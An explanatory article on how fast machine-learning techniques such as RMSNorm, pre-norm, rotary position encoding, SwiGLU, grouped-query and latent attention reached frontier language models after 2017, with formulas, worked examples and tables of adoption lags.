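# How fast published machine learning techniques reached frontier AI systems after 2017

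## Background: how a language model is built and where new techniques enter

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Software then picks one, appends it and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce an answer, a computer program or a proof. Nearly all of today's leading models descend from the transformer, a design that eight researchers working at Google published in June 2017. Engineers have since replaced most of its parts and added new ways of training and running it. Most of these changes first appeared in public papers. Some reached the strongest AI systems within weeks, while others took about five years.

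Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given date. The maker of a closed model keeps its trained parameters private and offers access only through a service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, whether or not its data and code are public. Outsiders can inspect the design of an open-weight model but often have to guess at that of a closed one, which makes it harder to determine when a technique was first used in a closed model.

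### Tokens, parameters and computation

Models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. For example, the software behind Google Translate, described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), split "Jet" into "J" and "et", and "feud" into "fe" and "ud", but kept common words such as "seat" and "orders" whole. A fixed list of fragments can therefore spell any word, including names and rare terms. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a list of about 37,000 tokens for translation between English and German. Its network turned each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the smaller of the paper's two main models.

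Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion of them, according to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. In each training step, the network predicts a token, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and a rule called the optimizer changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

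Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text, two for the prediction and four for the corrections. Training the larger 2017 transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or three and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Google's previous translation network had used about the same amount for English to German and scored 24.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The larger transformer scored 28.4, and the smaller one scored 27.3 with a seventh of the larger one's computation.

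### The transformer block

A transformer is a stack of near-identical blocks. The smaller 2017 model had six for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation. Most current language models use only the writing half, with many more blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately.

In the attention layer, the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the values. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values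 packed into matrices Q, K and V:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Suppose a token's scaled scores against two tokens are 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first token's value plus a little of the second's. The network divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key vector, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Large scores push nearly all the weight onto one token, which leaves almost no training signal. In the writing half, the network also sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so that each prediction depends only on what came before.

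One set of weights can capture only one pattern of relevance, so the 2017 model ran eight smaller attention computations, or heads, side by side, each with its own 64-number queries, keys and values. Together they needed about as much computation as one full-width head. Longer text adds more computation than the extra heads do, because attention scores every token against every other, and doubling the length quadruples the number of scores. Attention also doesn't account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a position signal, made from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, to each token's vector before the first layer.

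The feed-forward layer expands each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative values to zero, and projects the result back to 512. The layer has about 2.1 million weights, compared with roughly one million in the attention layer of the same block. Because the feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters, designers who want a much larger model without a matching rise in computation usually start with them.

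Two further parts make deep stacks trainable. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer needs to learn only a correction. Wu and colleagues had found that, in an older type of network, stacks without these connections worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. Adding the connections let them train eight-layer stacks. Normalization rescales the vectors so that they don't grow or shrink too much as they pass through the stack.

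None of these parts was entirely new in 2017. The transformer's novelty was that it dropped recurrence, the step-by-step processing of text that earlier systems relied on. A recurrent network must process word 50 before word 51, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits GPUs well.

The transformer's high-level structure has changed little since 2017. A side-by-side diagram in Oakland University's *The Modern Transformer Block* shows the same structure in 2017 and 2026, but with a different component in every position. Raschka, who compares open-weight designs up to April 2026, also finds recent models surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

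### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Nobody has to label anything, because the correct token is already in the text. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, credit this approach with making very large models possible, because unlabelled text is far more plentiful than labelled examples.

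A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is the later training that shapes its behaviour and skills, using example answers, human judgements or problems whose answers a computer can check.

Inference means running the finished model for users. The model produces one token at a time, and computing each one requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Software keeps these in memory, in a store called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. Even the smaller 2017 transformer, with its six decoder blocks, would store 6,144 numbers per token, or about 614 million for a text of 100,000 tokens. When a large model serves many users at once, memory is often the bottleneck.

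The table groups the main techniques published or adopted since 2017 by these stages. Several belong to more than one stage. For example, a developer chooses a form of attention before pretraining but gets most of the benefit at inference.

| Stage | Technique | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Layer normalization in new places and simpler forms | Keeps the training of deep stacks stable |
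| Pretraining | Rotary position encoding | Represents the distance between tokens inside attention itself |
| Pretraining | Gated activations such as SwiGLU | Get better predictions from a feed-forward layer of similar cost |
| Pretraining, for inference | Grouped-query, latent and sliding-window attention | Shrink the KV cache |
| Pretraining | Mixture-of-experts | Adds parameters without a matching rise in computation per token |
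| Pretraining and inference | FlashAttention | Computes the same attention with less traffic to slow memory |
| Pretraining and inference | Low-precision arithmetic | Stores numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory and time |
| Pretraining | Muon, an optimizer | Reaches the same prediction error with less computation |
| Post-training | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Moves answers toward those that people prefer |
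| Post-training | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Improves long reasoning in mathematics and programming |
| Post-training | Distillation | Trains one model on the outputs of another, often a stronger one |
| Post-training | LoRA | Adapts a model by training small added matrices, with far less memory |
| Inference | Speculative decoding | Uses a small model to draft tokens that the large one checks in a batch |

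Mixture-of-experts replaces one feed-forward layer with many, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Raschka reports that DeepSeek V3 has nine experts active at a time in each such layer, so a token passes through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

The stage also affects when a developer can try a technique. A new position encoding or mixture-of-experts layer usually has to wait for the next pretraining run, because pretraining fits the parameters to it. FlashAttention changes how the hardware carries out a calculation but not the calculation itself, so engineers can add it to an existing model. Developers can also apply LoRA to a finished model, and they can use speculative decoding without changing the large model's parameters.

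### The longer waits before 2017

Three of the ideas behind modern neural networks took far longer to reach ordinary products.

Backpropagation works backward from a network's error, layer by layer, to find how much each parameter contributed to it. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it for neural networks. Narrow commercial uses followed in the 1990s. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton date mass use to 2012, when Google put a deep network into voice search on Android phones. That was 26 years after the 1986 paper and 42 years after the thesis.

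In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2012 paper reissued in 2017 with a new prologue, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton attribute the delay to deep networks needing far more labelled data and "hugely more computation" than anyone had in the 1980s. Many researchers wrongly concluded from the early failures that training a deep network from random starting weights was too hard.

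Convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, did better at first. Kunihiko Fukushima proposed the layout around 1980, without backpropagation. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trained such a network with backpropagation to read handwritten postal codes. Banks were using a descendant in cheque-reading machines by 1996. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reported that the system read several million cheques a day. Seven years from paper to product is not especially slow, but a handwritten digit is a small, simple image that a network with about 60,000 parameters could handle.

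Convolutional networks did not succeed on ordinary photographs until 2012, when one built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won that year's ImageNet object recognition contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and it had 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as the earlier network. They wrote that convolutional networks had until then been "prohibitively expensive" to apply at scale to high-resolution images. They trained theirs in five or six days by writing their own efficient code and running it on two graphics cards made for gaming.

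Data on this scale were just as recent. Earlier collections of labelled images typically held tens of thousands of pictures, while ImageNet held around 15 million, of which the contest used 1.2 million for training. Its creator, Fei-Fei Li, met a lot of doubt while building it. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she recalled in an interview that the newsletter Understanding AI quotes in *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. After the contest results ended that doubt, image recognition moved quickly into consumer products. In May 2013 Google showed a search tool that found people's own photos by their visual content (Rosenberg, 2013, *Improving Photo Search*).

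Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a memory cell and learned gates that control what the cell keeps. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the standard account in 1997, to address the fading of the training signal over long sequences. In 2015 Google rebuilt its voicemail transcription around LSTMs and roughly halved the error rate, as Beaufays (2015) recounts in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*. Voice search got a new LSTM system that September, and Google Translate switched to one in November 2016. These systems came 18 or 19 years after the 1997 publication, but commercial use may have started earlier. Beaufays dates the first LSTM in Android's speech recognizer to May 2012. A post from the same team six weeks later, *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015), describes the 2012 system as an ordinary deep network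 and the LSTM as a later step. The second account seems more likely, but even the 2012 date is 15 years after the 1997 publication.

Slowness was a major weakness of LSTMs. For voice search, Sak and colleagues had to make the network process audio in larger chunks and compute less often, then train it to remove a delay of about 300 milliseconds, before they could launch it. In translation, Wu and colleagues named slow training, slow inference and poor handling of rare words as the main obstacles. They addressed these by splitting words into fragments, using low-precision arithmetic and running the model on Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit.

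A lack of software tools slowed all three ideas to some degree. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton give part of the credit for deep learning's rise to free toolkits such as Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch, which automate backpropagation and let one group reuse another's model. Before these toolkits existed, a team trying a published idea often had to write much of the code itself.

Many techniques since 2017 have taken only months to reach frontier systems. That looks very short against this history, though the length of a lag depends heavily on which start and end dates one picks. One possible explanation is that new ideas in machine learning now mature quickly because the data, chips, software and money that earlier ideas lacked are already available. Another is that most of these techniques are easy to adopt because they are small changes to a design that already works. In that case, a really different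 idea may take much longer or may not, and these short lags can't settle which.

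## How an adoption lag is measured, with layer normalization as the example

Two measures of adoption lag are useful. Time to first large use is the number of months from a technique's first public description to its first documented use in a model or service near the frontier at the time. Time to standard practice runs from the same date until most newly documented leading models use the technique, so it depends on many teams, whereas one team's decision can end the first lag.

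Under both measures, the start and end dates are open to argument. The lag can be counted from a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), the release of code, or the conference that accepts the paper a few months later. It can end when a developer trains a model, releases it or discloses its design. These events can be more than a year apart, and some developers never disclose the design.

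Layer normalization, the rescaling step in each transformer block, is a good example because the changes to it are small and fairly easy to date. Since 2017 engineers have simplified its formula, moved it elsewhere in the block and added it to the queries and keys. The lag ranges from less than zero to more than four years, depending on the change and on which dates are compared.

### From LayerNorm to RMSNorm

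The 2017 transformer used a formula called LayerNorm, which works on one token's vector x at a time. It takes the mean μ and the variance σ² of the numbers in the vector and computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, γ and β are learned vectors that rescale and shift each entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In October 2019, Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed leaving out the mean and the shift:

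RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) is the square root of the average of the squared entries

The vector (−1, −1, 7, 7) has a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 4 and an RMS of 5. With γ set to one and β to zero, LayerNorm turns it into (−1, −1, 1, 1), and RMSNorm turns it into (−0.2, −0.2, 1.4, 1.4). Doubling every entry changes neither result. Adding 10 to every entry doesn't change the LayerNorm result either, but RMSNorm now gives about (0.66, 0.66, 1.25, 1.25). Zhang and Sennrich hypothesized that LayerNorm works because rescaling its input doesn't change its output, and that being unaffected by shifts adds little. When the entries average zero, the two formulas give the same result.

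They tested this on several kinds of network. In a recurrent translation model, 1,000 training steps took 665 seconds with LayerNorm and 501 with RMSNorm. On two test sets, LayerNorm's BLEU scores were 22.6 and 23.6, and RMSNorm's were 22.4 and 23.7. Across all their models, RMSNorm cut running time by 7% to 64%. The argument for RMSNorm was therefore that it was faster and gave results of similar quality. Later theoretical work has not shown that one method is clearly better. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) warns that not subtracting the mean may lose some benefits for training, while Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, found that neither formula is always less sensitive to small disturbances in its input.

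Zhang and Sennrich called RMSNorm a "drop-in replacement" and released their code with the paper, so a developer starting a new model could have tried it immediately. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, is the usual candidate for its first large use. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes Gopher as GPT-2's architecture with two modifications, one of them RMSNorm. It came out in December 2021, 26 months after Zhang and Sennrich's paper.

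However, Gopher's model card, a standard summary sheet in the same paper, dates the model to December 2020. DeepMind collected its web text only that November, so it probably settled the design around then. Measured to December 2020, the lag is 14 months, and DeepMind did not publish the result for another year. Gopher has no release date because DeepMind did not make it public. Counting only models that outsiders could run moves the end date to Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, for a lag of 40 months.

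Even Gopher's place as the first is open to dispute. Google's T5, which had up to 11 billion parameters, came out in October 2019, the same month as the RMSNorm paper. Its developers described a simplified layer normalization that only rescales, with no shift. If that counts as RMSNorm, the lag is zero. *Transformers without Tears*, also from October 2019, introduced ScaleNorm, which uses nearly the same formula but with one learned scale for the whole vector. When several groups arrive at an idea at about the same time, it is hard to tell whose paper later users were adopting.

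### Pre-norm and post-norm

The 2017 paper put normalization after each layer, an arrangement now known as post-norm. Most later models put it before, which is pre-norm. With F standing for an attention or feed-forward layer, the two are

Post-norm: x becomes LayerNorm(x + F(x))

Pre-norm: x becomes x + F(LayerNorm(x))

In post-norm, every layer normalizes the sum from its residual connection. In pre-norm, each layer takes a normalized copy of the vector as input and adds its output to the original, unnormalized vector. A final normalization follows the last layer, before the prediction.

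*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that a freshly initialized post-norm transformer has large gradients near its output. Gradients determine how far each parameter moves, so a normal step size can derail training at the start. Practitioners avoided this with a warm-up, in which the step size begins close to zero and rises over thousands of steps. In the paper's German-to-English test, a post-norm model scored about 34 BLEU with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-norm models trained without warm-up reached results comparable to the baselines in less time. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), pre-norm lowers performance somewhat, but most developers accept this for the sake of stability.

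Xiong and colleagues' preprint appeared in February 2020. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 a year earlier, and *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports moving layer normalization to the input of each sub-block. The lag is therefore minus 12 months, or minus 17 if measured from the July 2020 conference.

A negative lag usually means that the start date is wrong. Xiong and colleagues explained pre-norm, but earlier papers that they cite had already used it. Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli posted one of these in September 2018, five months before GPT-2. Another, from an OpenAI group led by Rewon Child, a coauthor of GPT-2, appeared two months after GPT-2. In that case, the same people had used the technique in their largest model before they published the paper that others now cite for it.

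Code can give an even earlier date. Raschka points out in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper* that the 2017 paper's diagram shows post-norm, while the updated official code defaults to pre-norm. A reader replied with a link to a version that defaults to post-norm. Both may be right about different versions, so a code date should come from a specific version in the project's history.

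The end of the longer lag is less disputed. In February 2021, Narang, Chung and colleagues wrote in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* that all current transformer implementations had "unanimously adopted" pre-norm. Pre-norm therefore became standard within 29 months of Baevski and Auli's paper.

### Normalizing queries and keys

Query-key normalization, or QK-norm, normalizes each query and key vector inside the attention layer before the dot product. Without it, these vectors can grow so long that their dot products make training unstable, even after division by √dₖ. Suppose a head uses vectors of 64 numbers and RMSNorm's learned scales are all one. After RMSNorm, every query and key has length 8, so their dot product is between −64 and 64, and dividing by √64 gives a score between −8 and 8.

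Alex Henry and three colleagues proposed the idea in October 2020. Google researchers used it in a 22-billion-parameter model for images, published in February 2023. It appeared in well-documented language models later. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2, a fairly small open model, in November 2024, and Alibaba published its report on the much larger Qwen 3 in May 2025.

| Technique | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
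|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | Xiong and colleagues' preprint, February 2020 | GPT-2, February 2019 | −12 |
| Pre-norm | Baevski and Auli's preprint, September 2018 | GPT-2, February 2019 | 5 |
| RMSNorm | Preprint and code, October 2019 | Date on Gopher's model card, December 2020 | 14 |
| RMSNorm | Conference, December 2019 | Gopher paper, December 2021 | 24 |
| RMSNorm | Preprint and code, October 2019 | Gopher paper, December 2021 | 26 |
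| RMSNorm | Preprint and code, October 2019 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 40 |
| QK-norm | Preprint, October 2020 | Google's image model, February 2023 | 28 |
| QK-norm | Preprint, October 2020 | OLMo 2 release, November 2024 | 49 |
| QK-norm | Preprint, October 2020 | Qwen 3 report, May 2025 | 55 |

The most practical convention is to measure from the first public description of a technique to the first public documentation of its use, because both dates exist for most techniques. By this measure, RMSNorm took 26 months to reach Gopher. DeepMind took at most that long to try the idea, since the figure includes the year before it published Gopher.

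### A table of 53 models

Measuring time to standard practice requires a list of models. One public table covers 53, from the original transformer in June 2017 to two small models in December 2025. For each model, it gives a month, the type and position of normalization, the position encoding (such as rotary encoding, or RoPE), the activation (such as SwiGLU) and the form of attention (such as grouped-query attention). It also lists the vocabulary size, any use of mixture-of-experts and any special stability measures.

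Of the table's 12 models dated from October 2019 to the end of 2022, only Gopher and its successor Chinchilla use RMSNorm. All five models from 2023 use it, as do 15 of 18 from 2024 and 14 of 15 from 2025. On this evidence, RMSNorm became standard practice during 2023, about 40 months or a little more after the paper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says all modern language models use it, which is a slight exaggeration, since the table lists Cohere's Command A, from March 2025, with LayerNorm. QK-norm had not passed the halfway mark by the end of 2025, when the table lists it for six of the year's 15 models.

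These shares cover only models with published designs. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are missing, so a technique could have been standard inside closed models for years without showing up. The entries are also far from independent, since six of the 53 are versions of Meta's Llama and other teams copied its design. *LLaMA* (2023) credits pre-norm to GPT-3 and RMSNorm to Zhang and Sennrich. *TinyLlama* (2024), which describes a small open model, reports adopting pre-norm "following Llama" and also uses RMSNorm. The jump in 2023 may therefore reflect one influential release more than many separate judgements that RMSNorm was better.

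Individual entries need checking against the developers' reports. The table puts OLMo 2 under pre-norm, but Budzinskiy and colleagues point out that its developers normalize the output of each layer before adding it to the residual path, which is neither pre-norm nor the original post-norm. The table also lists T5 with ordinary LayerNorm, although its developers described a simplified version. Research papers contain similar errors. For example, Xiong and colleagues cite GPT-2 as post-norm, which contradicts OpenAI's description. One wrong entry hardly changes the share of models using a technique in a given year, but it can move the date of first use by years.

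### Ideas that never get a date

Averaging completed lags would make recent ideas look fast even if every date in the table were correct. Suppose that, every year, half of new ideas take one year to reach a large model and half take five. At the end of 2025, the average completed lag would be three years for ideas from 2018 but only one year for ideas from 2023, because the slow ideas from 2023 wouldn't have arrived yet. A fairer comparison would use the share of each year's ideas that reached a large model within a fixed period, such as two years.

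That comparison requires a list of the ideas that failed, which histories of adoption rarely include. Narang and colleagues, most of them at Google, came closest to providing one. They rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase and tested each against the same baseline, a 223-million-parameter model that already used pre-norm. They kept the training settings fixed and held either the parameter count or the amount of computation roughly constant. After pretraining, they measured each version on language understanding, summarization and question answering, and they trained separate copies for translation.

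Most of the changes did not help. The ones that did were mostly small adjustments, changes that added parameters or computation, or ideas first developed in the same codebase. RMSNorm was one of the changes that helped. It lowered the final pretraining loss from 1.838 to 1.821, raised scores on all four tasks and ran about 5% faster, a speed-up below Zhang and Sennrich's range.

Narang and colleagues checked whether they had built the other methods badly or tuned them too little. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the baseline. They favored the explanation that many improvements depend on details of the inventors' original code.

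The test was a fairly good guide to later adoption. RMSNorm, SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts all did well in it and later became common in large models. DeepMind had probably chosen RMSNorm for Gopher before the results came out, so it must have had other reasons for choosing it. But if most published changes fail a fair test, the typical change is never adopted and has no adoption lag, so any history of adoption lags covers only an unusual minority.

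Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with newer ideas and larger models. They compared 19 modifications, some of them combinations, with a Llama-style baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each version on the same 23 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the baseline three times from different random starts.

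Six modifications scored above the range of chance variation. Some lucky results are to be expected when testing 19 modifications, and only two remained after a correction for this: Softpick, a modified softmax, and HybridNorm, which combines pre-norm in the attention layer with post-norm in the feed-forward layer. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed to train in all three attempts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the known instability of post-norm in deep stacks.

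The results of Zhao and colleagues are a little better than their title suggests, however. All seven promising candidates that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. QK-norm gained 1.4 points, up from 0.5 at the smaller size, where it had not survived the correction. The 3-billion-parameter baseline was trained only once, so an unlucky run could account for part of these gains. Some techniques may also become more useful as models grow. That would help explain why QK-norm took so long to be adopted. Its main attraction is stable training, which matters most in runs that are too expensive to repeat, and few teams were doing such runs in 2020.

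## Position encoding, gated activations and new forms of attention

In the same years, researchers also replaced the transformer block's position signal, the activation in its feed-forward layer and the way its attention heads store keys and values. By 2024 most new open-weight models used the same replacements. Developers have since made larger changes to attention, and these differ a lot between model families.

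### Rotary position embedding

With the 2017 transformer's position signal, the dot product of a query and a key depends on where both tokens are in the text, and the network has to learn to extract the distance between them. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) puts the distance into the dot product directly. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R(φ) is a rotation by the angle φ, a query q at position m and a key k at position n give

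R(mθ)q · R(nθ)k = q · R((n − m)θ)k

The positions appear on the right side only as their difference. Suppose a query and a key both start as (1, 0) and θ is 30 degrees. At positions 5 and 3, they point to 150 and 90 degrees, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their dot product is 0.5. At positions 105 and 103, the dot product is still 0.5. Each pair of numbers in a head rotates at its own speed. With the usual settings and heads of 64 numbers, the fastest pair makes a full turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000, so the pairs cover both short and long distances.

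Jianlin Su developed the method in Chinese-language blog posts in early 2021. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) appeared as a preprint on 20 April. On the same day EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, published an English explanation with code and its own tests. EleutherAI had worked from the blog posts, so the preprint's date is a slightly late starting point for measuring adoption.

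The preprint's experiments covered translation and BERT-type models, which process text but don't generate it. RoFormer clearly beat BERT on three of six language-understanding datasets, according to *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024). The tests in EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* were more relevant to developers of large language models. In a 125-million-parameter model similar to GPT-3, RoPE reached a loss of 2.759, against 2.809 with GPT-3's learned positions and 2.801 with T5's method. At about 1.4 billion parameters, on different text, the respective losses were 2.173, 2.240 and 2.223. The larger model also converged about 30% faster with RoPE than with learned positions, and RoPE added only 1% to 3% to the running time.

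EleutherAI had already put RoPE into several of its code libraries. It used one of them to train the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, whose release InfoQ (2021) covered that July. GPT-J was far smaller than GPT-3, and RoPE was first used near the frontier in Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM in April 2022, 12 months after the preprint. Meta used it in LLaMA in February 2023, and *LLaMA* names EleutherAI's GPT-Neo as the inspiration. All five models from 2023 in the 53-model table use RoPE, so it became standard within about two years.

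### SwiGLU

Where the original feed-forward layer starts with one projection of a token's vector x, a gated layer computes two and multiplies them entry by entry, so that one controls how much of the other passes through. Dauphin and colleagues had used such gates in convolutional language models in 2016. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors, tried several versions in transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The version that most developers later chose is SwiGLU:

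FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂, where Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If an entry of xV is 3 and the matching entry of xW is 2, Swish gives about 1.76 and the product is about 5.3. If the entry of xW is −2 instead, Swish gives about −0.24 and the product is about −0.7, so the gate is nearly closed.

A SwiGLU feed-forward layer has three weight matrices instead of two, which would make it 50% larger at the same inner width. LLaMA's developers offset this by reducing the inner width by a third. In the small 2017 transformer, the same change would reduce the inner width from 2,048 to about 1,365 and keep the layer at 2.1 million weights.

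PaLM was also the first large model with SwiGLU, 26 months after Shazeer's paper. Google had already used a close relative, GEGLU, in a revised T5 from October 2020. Counting any gated layer of this family would cut the lag to eight months, although the revised T5 was much smaller than GPT-3. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) covers the revised T5 and Google's later Gemma, which also uses GEGLU. LLaMA adopted SwiGLU 36 months after Shazeer's paper, and the other four models from 2023 in the 53-model table use it too.

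Developers adopted SwiGLU without knowing why it works. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) says the theoretical reasons for the success of gated layers are still poorly understood. In August 2026, researchers were still testing basic features of the design. For example, *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tests whether SwiGLU needs Swish to keep growing as its input grows, by comparing SwiGLU with a gate that closes again at high inputs.

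### Sharing and compressing keys and values

When a model writes an answer, the hardware has to load the model's weights and the whole KV cache from memory for every new token. In *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), Shazeer proposed multi-query attention to reduce the amount of data loaded. Each head keeps its own queries, but all heads share one set of keys and values.

PaLM used multi-query attention too, 29 months after that paper. (The 53-model table wrongly lists PaLM with ordinary multi-head attention.) Sharing one key-value head did not by itself save much memory on PaLM's hardware, because engineers usually divide attention among chips by head, and with only one key-value head every chip needs its own copy of the cache. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports that giving each chip the caches for different texts instead raised the longest text that fit in memory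 from 660 tokens to 43,000 in one setting with 64 chips.

RoPE, SwiGLU and multi-query attention were 12, 26 and 29 months old when they appeared in PaLM. Their lags therefore depended heavily on when Google trained its next very large model, and less on how hard each idea was to develop.

In May 2023, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues proposed grouped-query attention in *GQA*. Each group of query heads shares one key-value head, which gave quality close to that of ordinary attention and speed close to that of multi-query attention. They also converted existing models using 5% of the original pretraining computation, so developers did not have to train new ones from scratch.

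Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, two months after the paper on grouped-query attention was published. The 70-billion-parameter version uses the technique (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Two months is very little time to pretrain and post-train such a model, so Meta had probably chosen the design before the paper appeared.

This version has 80 layers and 64 query heads, which share 8 key-value heads, according to *Attention Satisfies* (2023). Each key and each value has 128 numbers, so the cache holds 80 × 2 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token, one-eighth of what 64 separate key-value heads would need. At two bytes per number, that is about 328 KB per token instead of 2.6 MB.

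| Key-value heads | Numbers stored per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (ordinary multi-head attention) | 1,310,720 | 262 GB |
| 8 (grouped-query attention) | 163,840 | 33 GB |
| 1 (multi-query attention) | 20,480 | 4 GB |

Many current models can handle 100,000 tokens, which Llama 2 could not. The ordinary key-value cache for a single text of that length would have filled more than three 80 GB GPUs, a common data-center type in 2023.

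Multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the cache by compressing the information for all heads into one short vector per token, instead of sharing heads. Learned matrices then recover each head's keys and values from that vector. DeepSeek introduced MLA in DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, so there was no delay between its publication and its first large-scale use. The cache sizes in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* work out to 576 numbers per token per layer for DeepSeek V3, compared with 2,048 for the largest Llama 2.

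Other developers took longer to adopt MLA. The small MiniCPM3 had it by September 2024, but the first flagship outside DeepSeek to use it was Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025, 14 months after DeepSeek-V2. Raschka describes Kimi K2 as a scaled-up version of the DeepSeek V3 design. MLA then appeared in Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 and Z.ai's GLM-5 in February 2026.

### Sparse attention

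MLA shrinks the data stored for each token, but every new token still attends to all earlier ones. Sparse attention limits each token to some of the earlier ones. The simplest form is a sliding window, which covers only the most recent tokens, perhaps 128 or a few thousand. GPT-3 already used fixed sparse patterns in some layers in 2020, and Mistral 7B used a sliding window in every layer in September 2023.

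DeepSeek's method chooses tokens by their content. A small extra component, the indexer, scores the relevance of every earlier token using little computation, and the main attention layer then processes only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, about 2% of a 100,000-token text. This reduces computation and memory traffic, but the full cache has to stay in memory because any token may be needed later. Raschka accordingly lists the same cache size for DeepSeek-V3.2 as for V3.

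DeepSeek published an earlier method, Native Sparse Attention, in February 2025 and fully released V3.2 in December. GLM-5 combined MLA with DeepSeek's sparse attention two months later. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, reuses one layer's selection in the next three layers, which reduces the indexer's computation.

### Mamba and Gated DeltaNet

Some newer layers have no growing cache at all. They bring back the recurrence that the transformer had dropped, and summarize everything read so far in a state of fixed size. Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, the best known of these designs, in December 2023. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, write the core of its successor, Mamba-2, as

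Hₜ = aₜHₜ₋₁ + bₜuₜᵀ and rₜ = Hₜᵀcₜ

The state H is a matrix of numbers. At each token, the layer multiplies the old state by a, usually a little below one, and adds the new input u in the direction b. It then reads out r in the direction c. If a stays at 0.9, about 0.5% of a token's contribution is left after 50 more tokens, compared with 95% if a stays at 0.999. Earlier designs of this kind used the same settings for every token, but Mamba computes them from the input, so the network can learn how much of the state to keep at each token. The recurrence can also be computed with large matrix multiplications, which lets GPUs process a long training text in blocks and avoids the slowness of LSTMs.

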